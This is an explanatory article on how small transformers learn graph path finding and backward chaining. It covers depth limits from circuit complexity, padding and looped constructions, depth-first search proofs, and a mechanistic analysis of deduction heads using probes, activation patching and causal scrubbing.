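# Graph search, path finding and multi-step deduction in small trained transformers

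## Path finding as a test of multi-step reasoning

Path finding is the task of getting from one point in a network to another by following connections. Researchers use it to study multi-step reasoning in transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, define multi-step reasoning as drawing conclusions through a sequence of intermediate steps, each building on the one before. It can be explicit, where the model writes out its steps as text (a chain of thought), or implicit, where the steps take place inside the model and only the answer appears.

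The implicit form is hard to study in a large language model because the answer may have appeared in its training text. Path finding avoids that problem. A program can generate unlimited new random graphs, the correct answer is always available, and researchers can count the steps each problem requires. Transformers with a million parameters or fewer can learn some versions of the task, and they are small enough to reverse-engineer. The main question is how many dependent steps a transformer can carry out in its fixed number of layers before it produces a single word or symbol.

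### The task

A graph is a set of nodes together with a set of edges that join them. A directed edge runs one way only: 1→2 leads from node 1, its source, to node 2, its target. A path is a chain of edges in which each edge starts where the last one ended, and a node is reachable from another if some path leads to it. In a tree, one node (the root) has no incoming edge, every other node has exactly one, and the root reaches them all. Nodes with no outgoing edge are leaves. Here is a tree with six nodes, whose edges all point downwards:

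```
      1
     / \
    2   3
   / \
  4   5
      |
      6
```

A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, so the tree has to become a list of edges. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, gave their model the edges as pairs of tokens, then the goal, then the root, and trained it to continue with the path. In that format the example reads roughly as follows, with the model's output after the colon:

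```
2→5  1→3  5→6  2→4  1→2  | goal 6 | start 1 :  2 5 6
```

They shuffled the edges during training so that their order would not reveal the answer. Only one path leads from the root of a tree to any given node, so each problem has a single correct answer. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used a wider class of graphs, directed acyclic graphs. In these, a node may have several incoming edges, but no path returns to its starting point. Their model outputs only the next node, and any node on any path to the goal counts as correct.

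In the example, the first token is the difficult one. Node 1 has edges to both 2 and 3, and nothing in those edges favours 2. But tracing back from the goal, the edge into 6 comes from 5, the edge into 5 comes from 2, and the edge into 2 comes from 1, so the right move is 2. Each look-up needs the node found by the previous one. This procedure, called backward chaining, starts at the goal and steps repeatedly to the predecessor until it reaches the current node. Searching forwards from node 1 would also work, but it has to try several branches, while the path back from the goal never forks in a tree.

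The later tokens are easier:

| Current node | Look-ups, starting from the goal | Next node |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 from 5, 5 from 2, 2 from 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 from 5, 5 from 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 from 5 | 6 |

If the model wrote the path in reverse, from the goal to the start, each token would need only one look-up. When it writes the path forward, it has to do the longest chain of look-ups before it produces the first token.

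A model could choose node 2 in this tree without tracing any path. Node 3 is a leaf and is not the goal, so the rule "never step to a leaf unless it is the goal" is enough. A rule like this, which predicts well on the data at hand without solving the task in general, is called a shortcut. Saparov and colleagues measure how much search a problem requires by its lookahead, L = min{|P|, max |Sᵢ|}, where |P| is the length of the path to the goal and the |Sᵢ| are the lengths of the paths that leave the start and share no other node with P. In the example, P has three edges and the only other path from the start, 1→3, has one, so the lookahead is 1. Adding the edges 3→7 and 7→8 raises it to 3. The wrong branch is then as long as the right one, and they differ only in that the right one leads to node 6.

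### One forward pass

A transformer turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through its layers. The vector at a given position is the residual stream of that position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe it as a shared channel from which every component takes its input and to which every component adds its output. For layer ℓ the update has two parts:

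$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Attn stands for attention, which moves information between positions. At every position, each attention head computes three smaller vectors, called the query, key and value. The better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more of the second position's value the head copies to the first. A head whose query encodes "edge that ends in 5", and whose values carry the sources of edges, performs one backward look-up. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it yields one prediction.

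The equation also shows why the number of layers limits how many dependent look-ups the model can perform. Attention in layer ℓ reads h with index ℓ−1, which contains only what earlier layers have written, so two heads in the same layer cannot use each other's results. If look-up B needs the result of look-up A, B has to happen in a later layer. A model with six layers can therefore perform at most six attention operations in sequence before it outputs a token. Longer vectors or additional heads let the model do more in each layer, but they do not raise this limit.

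The limit applies to the number of dependent operations, which can be smaller than the number of edges in the path. Different positions can process different parts of the graph in parallel, and a later layer can combine their results, so one operation can cross several edges. How much depth this saves depends partly on what is theoretically possible and partly on what models learn in practice.

Writing out intermediate steps loosens the depth limit, because the model runs another forward pass for each new token and can use the tokens before it. Pan and colleagues therefore call depth the main bottleneck for implicit reasoning specifically. Depth can still limit explicit reasoning, however. Saparov and colleagues point out that a model that writes out its steps must still, in the worst case, search ahead within a single forward pass to avoid a wrong turn at the next step.

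### Paths as proofs

Path finding becomes logical deduction if each node stands for a statement and each edge A→B for the rule "if A then B". Given statement 1, the path 1, 2, 5, 6 is then a proof of statement 6, and each edge is one application of a rule. Saparov and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about an animal called Alice. Its rules are that mammals have fur and are warm-blooded, animals with fur shed, and warm-blooded animals can shiver. Given that Alice is a mammal, the task is to prove that she can shiver, so the correct first step is to infer that she is warm-blooded rather than that she has fur. Another rule is that birds are warm-blooded, so a backward search from "can shiver" forks at "warm-blooded", which would never happen in a tree.

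The term "backward chaining" comes from symbolic artificial intelligence, where programs prove a statement by finding a rule whose conclusion is that statement and then trying to prove the rule's premise.

Saparov and colleagues call the task equivalent to proof search in a simplified logic that nearly every richer logic contains. A model that fails at it will also fail at general proof search, but success does not show that a model can do general proof search, because each rule in the simplified logic has only one premise. A rule such as "if A and B, then C" requires combining two results, which a single edge cannot express. To check whether their findings depended on the symbolic format, they repeated the training with every edge rewritten as a sentence about invented categories, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and training went much the same way. These were small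 models trained from scratch on this one task, so the result is little evidence about models that have learned from ordinary text.

### Testing a claimed mechanism

High accuracy on such problems does not show how the model arrives at its answers. Researchers mostly rely on linear probes, activation patching and causal scrubbing to support a claim like "this model performs backward chaining".

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors after the model has been trained. For the six-node tree, they might train one to name the predecessor of the goal from the vector at the final position after the second layer. If the probe succeeds on new trees, the vector holds that information in a form that is easy to extract. This does not show that the model uses the information, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats as a main limitation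 of the method. In experiments on artificial data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks encoded properties their task did not require, and that probes could detect a property well above chance even where it was random noise. A probe can also mislead by memorising its training data. To check for this, researchers can use a control task with randomly assigned labels, which a probe can only solve by memorising. The gap between the probe's real score and its control score indicates how much the vectors contributed.

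Activation patching adds an intervention. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure that uses two prompts differing in one relevant respect. For the tree, the second prompt could have 3→6 in place of 5→6, which changes the correct first move from 2 to 3. Researchers run the model on the original prompt and save its internal activations. They then run it on the altered prompt, but overwrite the output of one component, such as a single head, with the saved version. If the answer changes from 3 back to 2, that activation was sufficient to restore the original behaviour. Patching from the altered prompt into the original tests whether the component was necessary. Researchers usually measure the effect as a change in the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the two answers.

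Restoring components and disrupting them can give different results. If a computation needs two components, disrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. If either component is enough on its own, disrupting one has no visible effect. A path finder that combined backward chaining with the rule about leaves would behave this way on easy trees, so a researcher who only disrupted components could conclude that the model wasn't using backward chaining. Some language models also contain backup heads, which become active when the usual ones fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these backups compensate for about 70% of the lost effect. They add that patching doesn't support conclusions about prompts outside the distribution the researcher chose.

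*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test a whole explanation at once. Researchers first state which component represents which quantity. They then replace each component's output with its output on a different input for which that quantity has the same value, and they give the components they consider irrelevant outputs from random inputs. Suppose the claim is that a certain head writes the node two edges above the goal. In the example that node is 2, so the head's output may come from any other tree whose goal lies two edges below a node 2, even if the rest of that tree is different. If the head also carries other information that the model needs, the swap makes the model perform worse.

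Brinkmann and colleagues express the damage as a share of recovered performance, where L is the loss, a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions:

$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

Their L_random is the loss of a model that gives every token the same score. A result of 1 means that the swaps do not increase the loss, and 0 means that the scrubbed model does no better than uniform guessing. For example, with invented losses of 2.80 for guessing, 0.01 for the intact model and 0.29 after scrubbing, the explanation recovers 90%. Redwood Research instead used randomly permuted labels as the baseline, which give a confident model a higher loss than uniform guessing would. A higher baseline loss raises the percentage recovered for the same scrubbed loss, so percentages from different studies are not directly comparable.

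Causal scrubbing is the most demanding of these tests, but it can still pass a false explanation. If two quantities always vary together in the data, the test cannot distinguish which one a component represents. It can also pass an incomplete explanation, such as one that omits a component that suppresses another. Middling scores are hard to interpret. Redwood Research's explanation of a small network that checks whether parentheses balance scored between 72% and 88%, depending on how detailed the claims were. A member of the team later wrote of such figures, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", but would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored about 95%. Scores that high are most likely in small models trained on one clean task.

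### What would count as multi-step reasoning

People who disagree about whether transformers reason often have different standards in mind, and at least three of them are worth keeping apart.

One standard is that the model should internally compute the intermediate results and then use them to reach its answer. For the six-node tree, the network should represent node 5 on the way to the answer 2, and changing this representation should change the answer. Pan and colleagues distinguish genuine reasoning from shortcuts in a similar way. In work they review on factual questions, genuine reasoning was accompanied by an internal representation of the intermediate entity, which shortcuts bypassed. A probe alone cannot show that a model meets this standard, because it can show that a representation is present but not that the model uses it.

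The method should also work on unseen problems. Memorising is easy to rule out for all but small trees. Sixteen nodes in a single line can be labelled in 16!, or about 2 × 10¹³, different ways, while Brinkmann and colleagues trained on 150,000 trees. Shortcuts are harder to rule out, because a rule that exploits a regularity in the random generator will also work on new trees from the same generator.

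Finally, the method should extend to longer problems than those in training. A model that Saparov and colleagues trained on lookaheads up to 12 also solved problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but none beyond that. A fixed number of layers can compute only a limited number of dependent steps, so a model may have learned a general method and still fail on problems that exceed this limit. If it fails well before the limit, it more likely learned something narrower.

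Some kinds of evidence bear on these standards more directly than others. Theorems about depth establish how long a problem a given number of layers could solve in principle, but not whether training will find the weights to solve it. Training experiments test this by varying the data and the objective, and measurements on large language models indicate how many steps those models can carry out without writing them down. Only analysis of a trained network's internals gives direct evidence about intermediate results, and each analysis covers a single network. Brinkmann and colleagues cite work in which small changes to the training settings led to a qualitatively different algorithm for the same task. They also caution that their own findings do not show that transformers have general reasoning capabilities.

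## How many layers graph search needs in theory

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but paths in a graph can be of any length. Results from complexity theory, which studies how the resources a problem requires grow with the size of the input, indicate that no fixed number of layers is likely to be enough for graphs of every size. They also indicate that the number of layers can grow much more slowly than the length of the path.

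### Constant depth

Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates that turn input bits into an output bit. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and output. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) defines TC0 as the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Gates may have any number of inputs, but the number of gates may grow only polynomially with input length. Each input length has its own circuit, and a simple procedure must be able to construct all of them. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) points out that without this condition, one could hard-code the answers to questions that no computer can decide.

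Circuits of this kind can add n numbers, multiply two numbers or divide one by another in constant depth. Attention is a weighted average, which consists mostly of such operations, so a single layer fits into a circuit of constant depth. L layers make the circuit L times deeper, so its depth is still constant if L is constant. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) traces this argument through several papers. In those papers, the softmax version required the model to store its numbers with O(log n) bits, that is, at most some constant times log n. Chiang showed that the conclusion still holds with polynomially many bits, so this extra precision would not let a transformer compute anything outside TC0.

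Directed reachability is in NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input size. A nondeterministic machine may guess, and it succeeds if any sequence of guesses succeeds. For reachability, it stores the current node and a step counter, guesses an outgoing edge at each step, and accepts if it reaches the goal. In a graph with a million nodes, the node and the counter each take about 20 bits.

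Reachability is also complete for NL, which means that every other problem in the class can be translated into a reachability question, and a TC0 circuit can do the translation. A constant-depth transformer that solved reachability on all graphs would therefore put all of NL inside TC0. Most complexity theorists believe that NL is larger, but nobody has proved it. Chiang likewise describes the separation of TC0 from NC1, which lies between TC0 and NL, as an assumption that researchers often make. Reachability is somewhat easier on trees, because a machine can trace the path back from the goal without guessing. That places the problem in L, the deterministic counterpart of NL, but theorists expect L to be larger than TC0 too.

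Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit that needs no such assumption. It applies to decoder-only models, the usual kind of language model, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions (causal masking). The task is to apply L functions in turn, each to the result of the one before. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order and ends with further arguments that most of the steps require. The positions that hold the functions cannot attend to these arguments, so they cannot combine steps in advance. They proved that L layers fail if the product of the number of heads, head dimension and bits of precision is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the length of the prompt, while L + 1 layers succeed with a small model.

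This lower bound describes growth and doesn't constrain models of practical size. For L = 2 the exponent is 1/256, so a prompt of a million tokens gives a threshold of about 1.06, which every real model exceeds. The proof also depends on the mask. Without it, O(log L) layers are enough for the same task, and Chen and colleagues explain that proving a comparable lower bound for unmasked models would require a breakthrough on long-standing open questions about circuits.

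### Doubling the known distance

The logarithm comes from joining paths together instead of extending them one edge at a time. In a chain of nine nodes, 1→2→3→…→9, checking whether 9 is reachable from 1 takes eight dependent steps if the search crosses one edge at a time. Suppose instead that every node keeps a record of the nodes it can reach, which at first contains only its direct successor. In each round, every node looks up the records of all the nodes in its own record and adds their contents.

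| | Distance covered | Record of node 1 | Record of node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| After round 1 | 2 | 2–3 | 6–7 |
| After round 2 | 4 | 2–5 | 6–9 |
| After round 3 | 8 | 2–9 | 6–9 |

Three doublings replace eight single steps. In the last round, node 1's record is extended with node 5's, which already reaches node 9. Node 5's record had to be computed before it was clear whether it would be needed, so the method saves time by doing more work in parallel, which suits a transformer.

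The method is called repeated squaring because it amounts to multiplying a matrix by itself. Let A have a 1 in row i and column j if i = j or there is an edge i→j, and a 0 otherwise. Multiplying A by itself, with AND in place of multiplication and OR in place of addition, marks all pairs at distance 2 or less. Squaring the result extends this to distance 4, and so on. A shortest path in a graph with n nodes has at most n − 1 edges, so log₂ n squarings, rounded up, are always enough. The distance covered can more than double with each layer. For a simplified transformer with L layers, *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) derives a limit of 3^L on the diameter, the longest shortest-path distance between two connected nodes.

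The results on logarithmic depth for graphs began with *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024), which related transformers to Massively Parallel Computation. This is a theoretical model of large computing clusters in which many machines, none with enough memory for the whole input, compute separately and exchange messages in rounds. Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with R + 1 layers can simulate a protocol of R rounds, and that such protocols can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to the transformer's depth. Known algorithms for clusters therefore carry over to transformers. In particular, O(log D) layers can identify the connected components of an undirected graph, where D is the largest diameter of any component.

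They also gave evidence that fewer layers would not be enough. This evidence relies on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, which says that the number of rounds needed to tell a single cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2 nodes grows at least in proportion to log N. The conjecture is another unproved assumption, though a well-established one. The resulting bound applies only to narrow models, whose width times the number of heads is well below D.

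Enough width can replace depth in this kind of analysis. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) reports that for constant-depth models on dense graphs, a width that grows linearly with the graph is necessary and sufficient for connectivity. This is probably compatible with the TC0 limit because the two results make different assumptions about MLPs. Sanford and colleagues let an MLP compute any function of the vector it receives, so if the vector were wide enough to hold the whole input, the MLP could solve the problem by itself. The TC0 limit applies to MLPs that perform ordinary arithmetic.

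### Directed graphs and padding

Directed graphs were harder to handle. In *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024) separated undirected connectivity, which is complete for L, from directed reachability and shortest paths, which are complete for NL. For the directed problems, they achieved logarithmic depth only with much wider vectors, whose length grows faster than the square root of the input length. They left open whether a smaller width would be enough with padding tokens, which are blank tokens added to the input that can serve as registers for intermediate results.

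Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, constructed a transformer that uses padding in this way and solves reachability on directed and undirected graphs alike. Its input contains one token for each of the n² ordered pairs of nodes, which states whether that edge exists, followed by n³ padding tokens, the start and the goal. After some preparation, the position for the pair (i, j) holds a bit B(i, j), which is 1 if i = j or there is an edge i→j. Two layers then perform one squaring:

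1. The padding position for (i, k, j) looks up B(i, k) and B(k, j), and stores a 1 if both are 1.
2. The position for (i, j) attends to the padding positions (i, k, j) for every k, and sets B(i, j) to 1 if any of them holds a 1.

In the nine-node chain, the padding position for (1, 5, 9) stores a 1 in the third round, because 5 is four edges from 1 and 9 is four edges from 5. The model repeats this block of two layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times with the same weights, which makes it a looped transformer. The loop is preceded by 17 layers, most of which compute which i, k and j each position stands for. One layer after the loop reads the bit for the start and the goal, bringing the total to 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers.

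An ordinary transformer can contain the repeated block as separate layers, so we can use the same count to work out how large a graph a model of fixed depth could handle. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that d layers are enough for all graphs with up to 2^((d−20)/2) vertices, which is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for d = 40. This formula leaves a margin for rounding. The layer count for n = 2,048 is 18 + 2 × 11 = 40, so 40 layers are enough for twice as many vertices. With either calculation, two additional layers double the number of vertices.

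As the graph grows, the number of padding tokens becomes impractical long before the number of layers does. A graph with 1,024 vertices requires 1,024³ padding tokens, or about a billion. Merrill and Sabharwal describe the limit for an 80-layer model, 2.1 billion vertices, as practically unbounded, but reaching it would take about 10²⁸ padding tokens. The construction is also of little use for smaller models, because the formula allows a 20-layer model a graph with only one vertex. Most of those 20 layers are for set-up, which a trained model might manage with fewer, so the theorem does not show that a six-layer model must fail.

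Some heads in the construction attend to later positions, which a standard language model cannot do. More padding can also compensate for this. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a causally masked model can imitate an unmasked one with ℓ layers and n tokens if it has ℓn extra padding tokens. These form one block for each layer, and each block attends to the block before it.

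Svete and colleagues show that constant-depth transformers with polynomially many padding tokens and sufficient numerical precision solve exactly the problems in TC0, whatever their width. So if TC0 and NL differ, padding cannot make up for constant depth, and solving reachability requires more layers as the graph grows.

### Depth-first search

The constructions for connectivity and reachability compute the answer in a single forward pass. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, asked how many layers a model needs if it writes out its search, including the wrong turns. They used depth-first search, which moves from the current node to an unvisited child or, if there is none, back to the node from which it first reached the current one. In the six-node tree from the introduction, with edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5 and 5→6, a search from 1 to 6 might produce the trace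 1 3 1 2 4 2 5 6. Each forward pass only has to produce the next node in the trace.

Even finding a child of the current node is difficult for a model with one layer. The prompt gives each edge as a source token followed by a target token. Attention in the first layer compares tokens as they entered the model, before a target token carries information about the source beside it, so the final position would have to collect a summary of almost the entire list of edges. Ma and Sojoudi prove that this requires a size of at least order N² on dense graphs with N nodes. Their proof uses a known result about a game in which Alice has a list of bits, Bob has the position of one entry, and Alice may send Bob a single message. Unless the message is about as long as the list, Bob cannot always recover the bit at his position.

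Size here means the number of heads times the width of the vectors times the bits of precision. This product is how much information one attention layer can deliver to a single position. It does not measure parameters or running time, and Ma and Sojoudi claim no advantage in either. Their weight matrices have on the order of N² entries whether the model has one layer or two, and writing down a dense graph takes on the order of N² tokens.

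With two layers, a size of O(N log N) is enough. The first layer copies each token's predecessor into its vector. Every target token then carries its whole edge, and every token of the trace carries the move that led to it. The second layer chooses the next node with two heads:

- The forward head finds the edges that leave the current node and gives their targets a score of about c₁. It subtracts this score again for nodes that are already in the trace.
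- The backtracking head finds the moves in the trace that entered or left the current node. A trip to a child and back cancels out, which leaves a smaller score of about c₂ on the node from which the search first arrived.

Suppose the trace so far is 1 3 1 2 4 2. The current node is 2, and its children are 4 and 5. Node 4 is already in the trace, so only 5 receives c₁. The moves into and out of node 2 were 1→2, 2→4 and 4→2. The last two cancel, which leaves 1→2, so node 1 receives c₂. Since c₁ is larger than c₂, the model outputs 5. If 5 had also been in the trace, the model would have output 1. The construction needs a constant number of heads, vectors with O(N) entries and O(log N) bits per entry. The construction could not be much smaller, because recording which of the N nodes the search has visited takes N bits.

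This model searches blindly, so at the start of the example it gives nodes 2 and 3 the same score, although only node 2 leads to the goal. With more layers, a model can look ahead before it moves. For k ≥ 3, Ma and Sojoudi construct a k-layer model that looks ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 2 steps for three layers, 3 for four, 5 for five and 9 for six. At each move, the model gives priority to an unvisited child that can reach the goal in at most 2^(k−3) edges. Node 2 is two edges from the goal, node 6, so a four-layer model would select it by this rule. A three-layer model would fall back on the lowest-numbered unvisited child, which is also node 2, but only because of how the nodes are labelled.

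The second layer of this larger model gives each edge a record of the nodes one step beyond its two ends. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles the range of these records, and the last layer selects the move. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs two layers for every doubling. Ma and Sojoudi's construction needs only one because each vector is wide enough to hold a whole set of reachable nodes, so the model does not have to spread the set over n³ padding tokens.

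The construction assumes unmasked attention. It tests only whether the goal is within range of each child and does not compare distances. If the goal is within range of several children, it picks the lowest-numbered one even if another is closer to the goal, so increasing the range exponentially does not guarantee an exponentially shorter search.

### Whether training finds the weights

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can produce their two-layer depth-first search when the first layer and most of the second are fixed. They train only the matrices that determine where the second layer's two heads attend. The training examples all use one graph, with its node labels shuffled in every possible way. In this graph, the search visits the children of a central node in turn and returns after each. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the error falls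 towards zero on every graph with the same number of nodes. The forward score grows twice as fast as the backtracking score, so the model learns to visit unvisited children before backtracking. The proof does not cover training all layers together or the deeper models that look ahead.

Experiments on related tasks suggest that training can find solutions of logarithmic depth. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky tested a task in which the model finds the previous occurrence of the last token, reads the token after it, and repeats this from that token, for k hops in total. In the sequence "b a e b c a b e b d e a", the previous a is followed by b, and the previous occurrence of that b is followed by c, so the answer for two hops is c. They proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough (rounding down), then trained models with two to six layers on a mixture of values of k up to 16. Models with four layers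 managed 4 hops, those with five managed 8, and those with six managed 16, which matches the theorem. However, each hop has only one possible continuation, so the task doesn't require choosing between branches.

Merrill and Sabharwal trained models to track the combined effect of a sequence of permutations, and did not train any on graphs. The depth required grew with the logarithm of the sequence length, by about 4.8 layers for each doubling.

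Transformers can fail to learn connectivity even on small graphs. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) used graphs with 2n nodes that form either one cycle or two cycles of n nodes each. The model has to decide whether two given nodes are connected, and if they are, they lie n edges apart. For n = 7, doubling the path length three times would cover the distance, yet a 10-million-parameter model failed to learn the task in 100,000 training steps. Larger models with 25 and 85 million parameters also needed sharply more training as n grew.

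Abbe and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the lack of partial clues. Any n − 1 edges look the same whether the graph has one cycle or two, so a model that has learned to combine only a few edges does no better than chance and gets no signal that it is making progress. The mixture of short and long problems in the hop task may have provided such a signal. For a variant with one or three cycles, they prove that gradient descent with a polynomial number of steps does not usefully improve on chance, even for large networks. The proof assumes random initial weights and unmasked attention. They conjecture that the same is true of every task in which no fixed number of input tokens gives a clue to the answer.

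## Backward chaining in a transformer trained on trees

The cycle graphs in the last experiment are hard to learn because no small set of edges gives a clue to the answer. In a tree, however, each look-up from the goal gives a node that is certain to be on the path. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a small transformer to find paths in trees almost without error, then worked out much of the procedure it had learned. Later researchers took up both the task and the result. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), for example, is a theoretical study of the same problem.

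### The model and its data

The task is a symbolic version of an earlier one in which language models drew conclusions from sentences. Each problem is a binary tree, where no node has more than two children, with 16 nodes numbered 0 to 15. The goal is a randomly chosen leaf. In the exact format that Brinkmann and colleagues used, the six-node tree from the introduction looks like this:

```
5→6 , 2→5 , 2→4 , 1→2 , 1→3 | 6 : 1
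```

The goal follows the bar and the root follows the colon. The token for an edge's target includes the arrow, so 6 and →6 are separate tokens, and the model has to learn that they refer to the same node.

The model has six layers with one attention head each, vectors of 128 numbers and 1.2 million parameters. Training it on 150,000 trees took less than a day on a single graphics card. Brinkmann and colleagues report 99.7% accuracy on 15,000 trees not in the training data. They describe this as an exact-match score, so a path with even one wrong node would count as wrong.

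Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, tried to reproduce the study from its published code and found that the code scored each token separately rather than each whole path. A model that gets 99.7% of tokens right, with independent errors, gets only about 97% of ten-token paths completely right. But when they trained a model of the same size and scored whole paths, it reached 99.9%, so the near-perfect accuracy doesn't depend on the scoring.

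Published estimates of the number of possible trees differ, but all are far too large for memorisation to explain this accuracy. Brinkmann and colleagues give the formula (n + 1)! · C(n) for trees with n + 1 nodes, where C(n) is the n-th Catalan number, (2n)! / ((n + 1)! n!). For 16 nodes this comes to about 2 × 10²⁰, but Maltoni and Ferrara cite the same formula for a figure of 2 × 10¹⁹. Both figures are too high for this task because C(n) counts trees whose nodes may have any number of children, and counts two trees separately if they differ only in the order of the children. Excluding these extra cases leaves about 3 × 10¹⁷ labelled binary trees with 16 nodes.

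### One edge per layer

The first layer prepares the edges for later look-ups. In the edge 5→6, the position of the token →6 starts with no information about the edge's source. The head in layer 1 attends from this position to the previous token, 5, and copies it, so the position then holds both ends of the edge. The same happens at the target token of every other edge. Brinkmann and colleagues call this edge token concatenation.

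The same head also copies the goal to the final position, which holds the root token 1 when the model is about to write its first node. A single head can do both because it computes a separate query at each position.

The heads in the later layers then climb the tree. At the final position, each of them finds the edge that ends in the node found most recently and copies the source of that edge. Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads. For the six-node tree, the steps at the final position are:

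| Layer | Token the head attends to | Node it copies | Edges above the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the goal, 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | →6, in the edge 5→6 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | →5, in the edge 2→5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | →2, in the edge 1→2 | 1 | 3 |

The climb has now reached the current node, 1. The node found just before it was 2, so 2 is the correct next move. There are no more edges for layers 5 and 6 to follow. Brinkmann and colleagues observed something similar on slightly longer paths, where the head in layer 6 does not act as a deduction head when the root is four edges above the goal.

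After the model writes 2, that token becomes the final position, and the next forward pass starts again from the goal with one fewer edge to climb.

Since the first layer is needed for preparation, a model with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges this way. The limit for this model is five edges, but a path in a tree with 16 nodes can have up to 15. For longer paths, the model also chains backwards from other positions, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. When that is not enough, it uses a rule about leaves.

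Climbing one edge per layer is much slower than the theory in the previous section allows. If the model could carry out one round of doubling per layer, four rounds would cover 15 edges. A looped transformer could reuse one deduction head for each step, but this model's layers have separate weights, so training had to produce a similar head several times, each able to work with the output of the head before it.

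### Deduction heads and induction heads

Deduction heads are closely related to induction heads, which researchers had already found in ordinary language models. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If token A is followed by B, and A appears again later, the head predicts B. Maltoni and Ferrara explain that this takes at least two layers, because the model first has to copy A to the position of B.

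Both kinds of head depend on that first copy but use it differently. After layer 1, the position of B holds both its own token, B, and the copied token, A. A later head can search for one of these and retrieve the other.

| | Induction head | Deduction head |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | `[A][B] … [A] → [B]` | `[A][B] … [B] → [A]` |
| Searches for | the copied A | B itself |
| Retrieves | B itself | the copied A |
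| Given the edge 5→6 | goes from 5 to 6 | goes from 6 to 5 |

In a tree, the induction head would move down from parent to child, while the deduction head moves up from child to parent. Each node has at most one parent, so a single head that puts nearly all its attention on one token is well suited to moving up.

Maltoni and Ferrara used a smaller model, with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs, to test how much the direction of the path matters. After 50 epochs (passes through the training data), it reached only 54% accuracy on paths from the root to a leaf. Accuracy was probably even that high because many nodes have only one child, so a model can complete some paths with few or no choices. A model of the same size trained to write the path from the leaf to the root reached 99.7% after two epochs. Each token of this reversed path requires only one look-up, which two layers can perform.

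### Probes and weights

Brinkmann and colleagues first used linear probes to check what information layer 1 adds. They trained each probe on 8,000 examples and tested it on another 8,000. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect probe scores 1.

| Position the probe reads | What it predicts | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 |
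|---|---|---|---|
| Target token of an edge | the complete edge | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Source token of an edge | the complete edge | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Token in the path | the goal | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The low scores before layer 1 make the results more convincing because they show that the probes could not have computed the answers from the tokens alone. The source positions are also a useful comparison, because each source comes just before its target in the prompt and causal masking prevents the source position from attending to the target. If the probes had succeeded there too, something other than the proposed copying would have been responsible.

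The weights of the first two layers show how the copying and the first look-up work. An attention head has a matrix, W_QK, that converts the vectors at two positions into an attention score. For layer 1, Brinkmann and colleagues calculated the scores from the position vectors alone, which are the rows of W_P:

$$M^0_{QK} = W_P\,W^0_{QK}\,W_P^{T}$$

The scores are highest between each target position and the source position just before it. From every position after the goal, the head attends to the goal. It can do this without information about which nodes the tokens represent, because every prompt has 15 edges in the same format and the goal always comes at the same place. The head would therefore probably fail on a prompt with a different number of edges.

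The calculation for layer 2 is about the nodes themselves:

$$M^1_{QK} = \left(\mathrm{MLP}^0(W^0_{OV}W_E) + W^0_{OV}W_E\right) W^1_{QK}\,W_E^{T}$$

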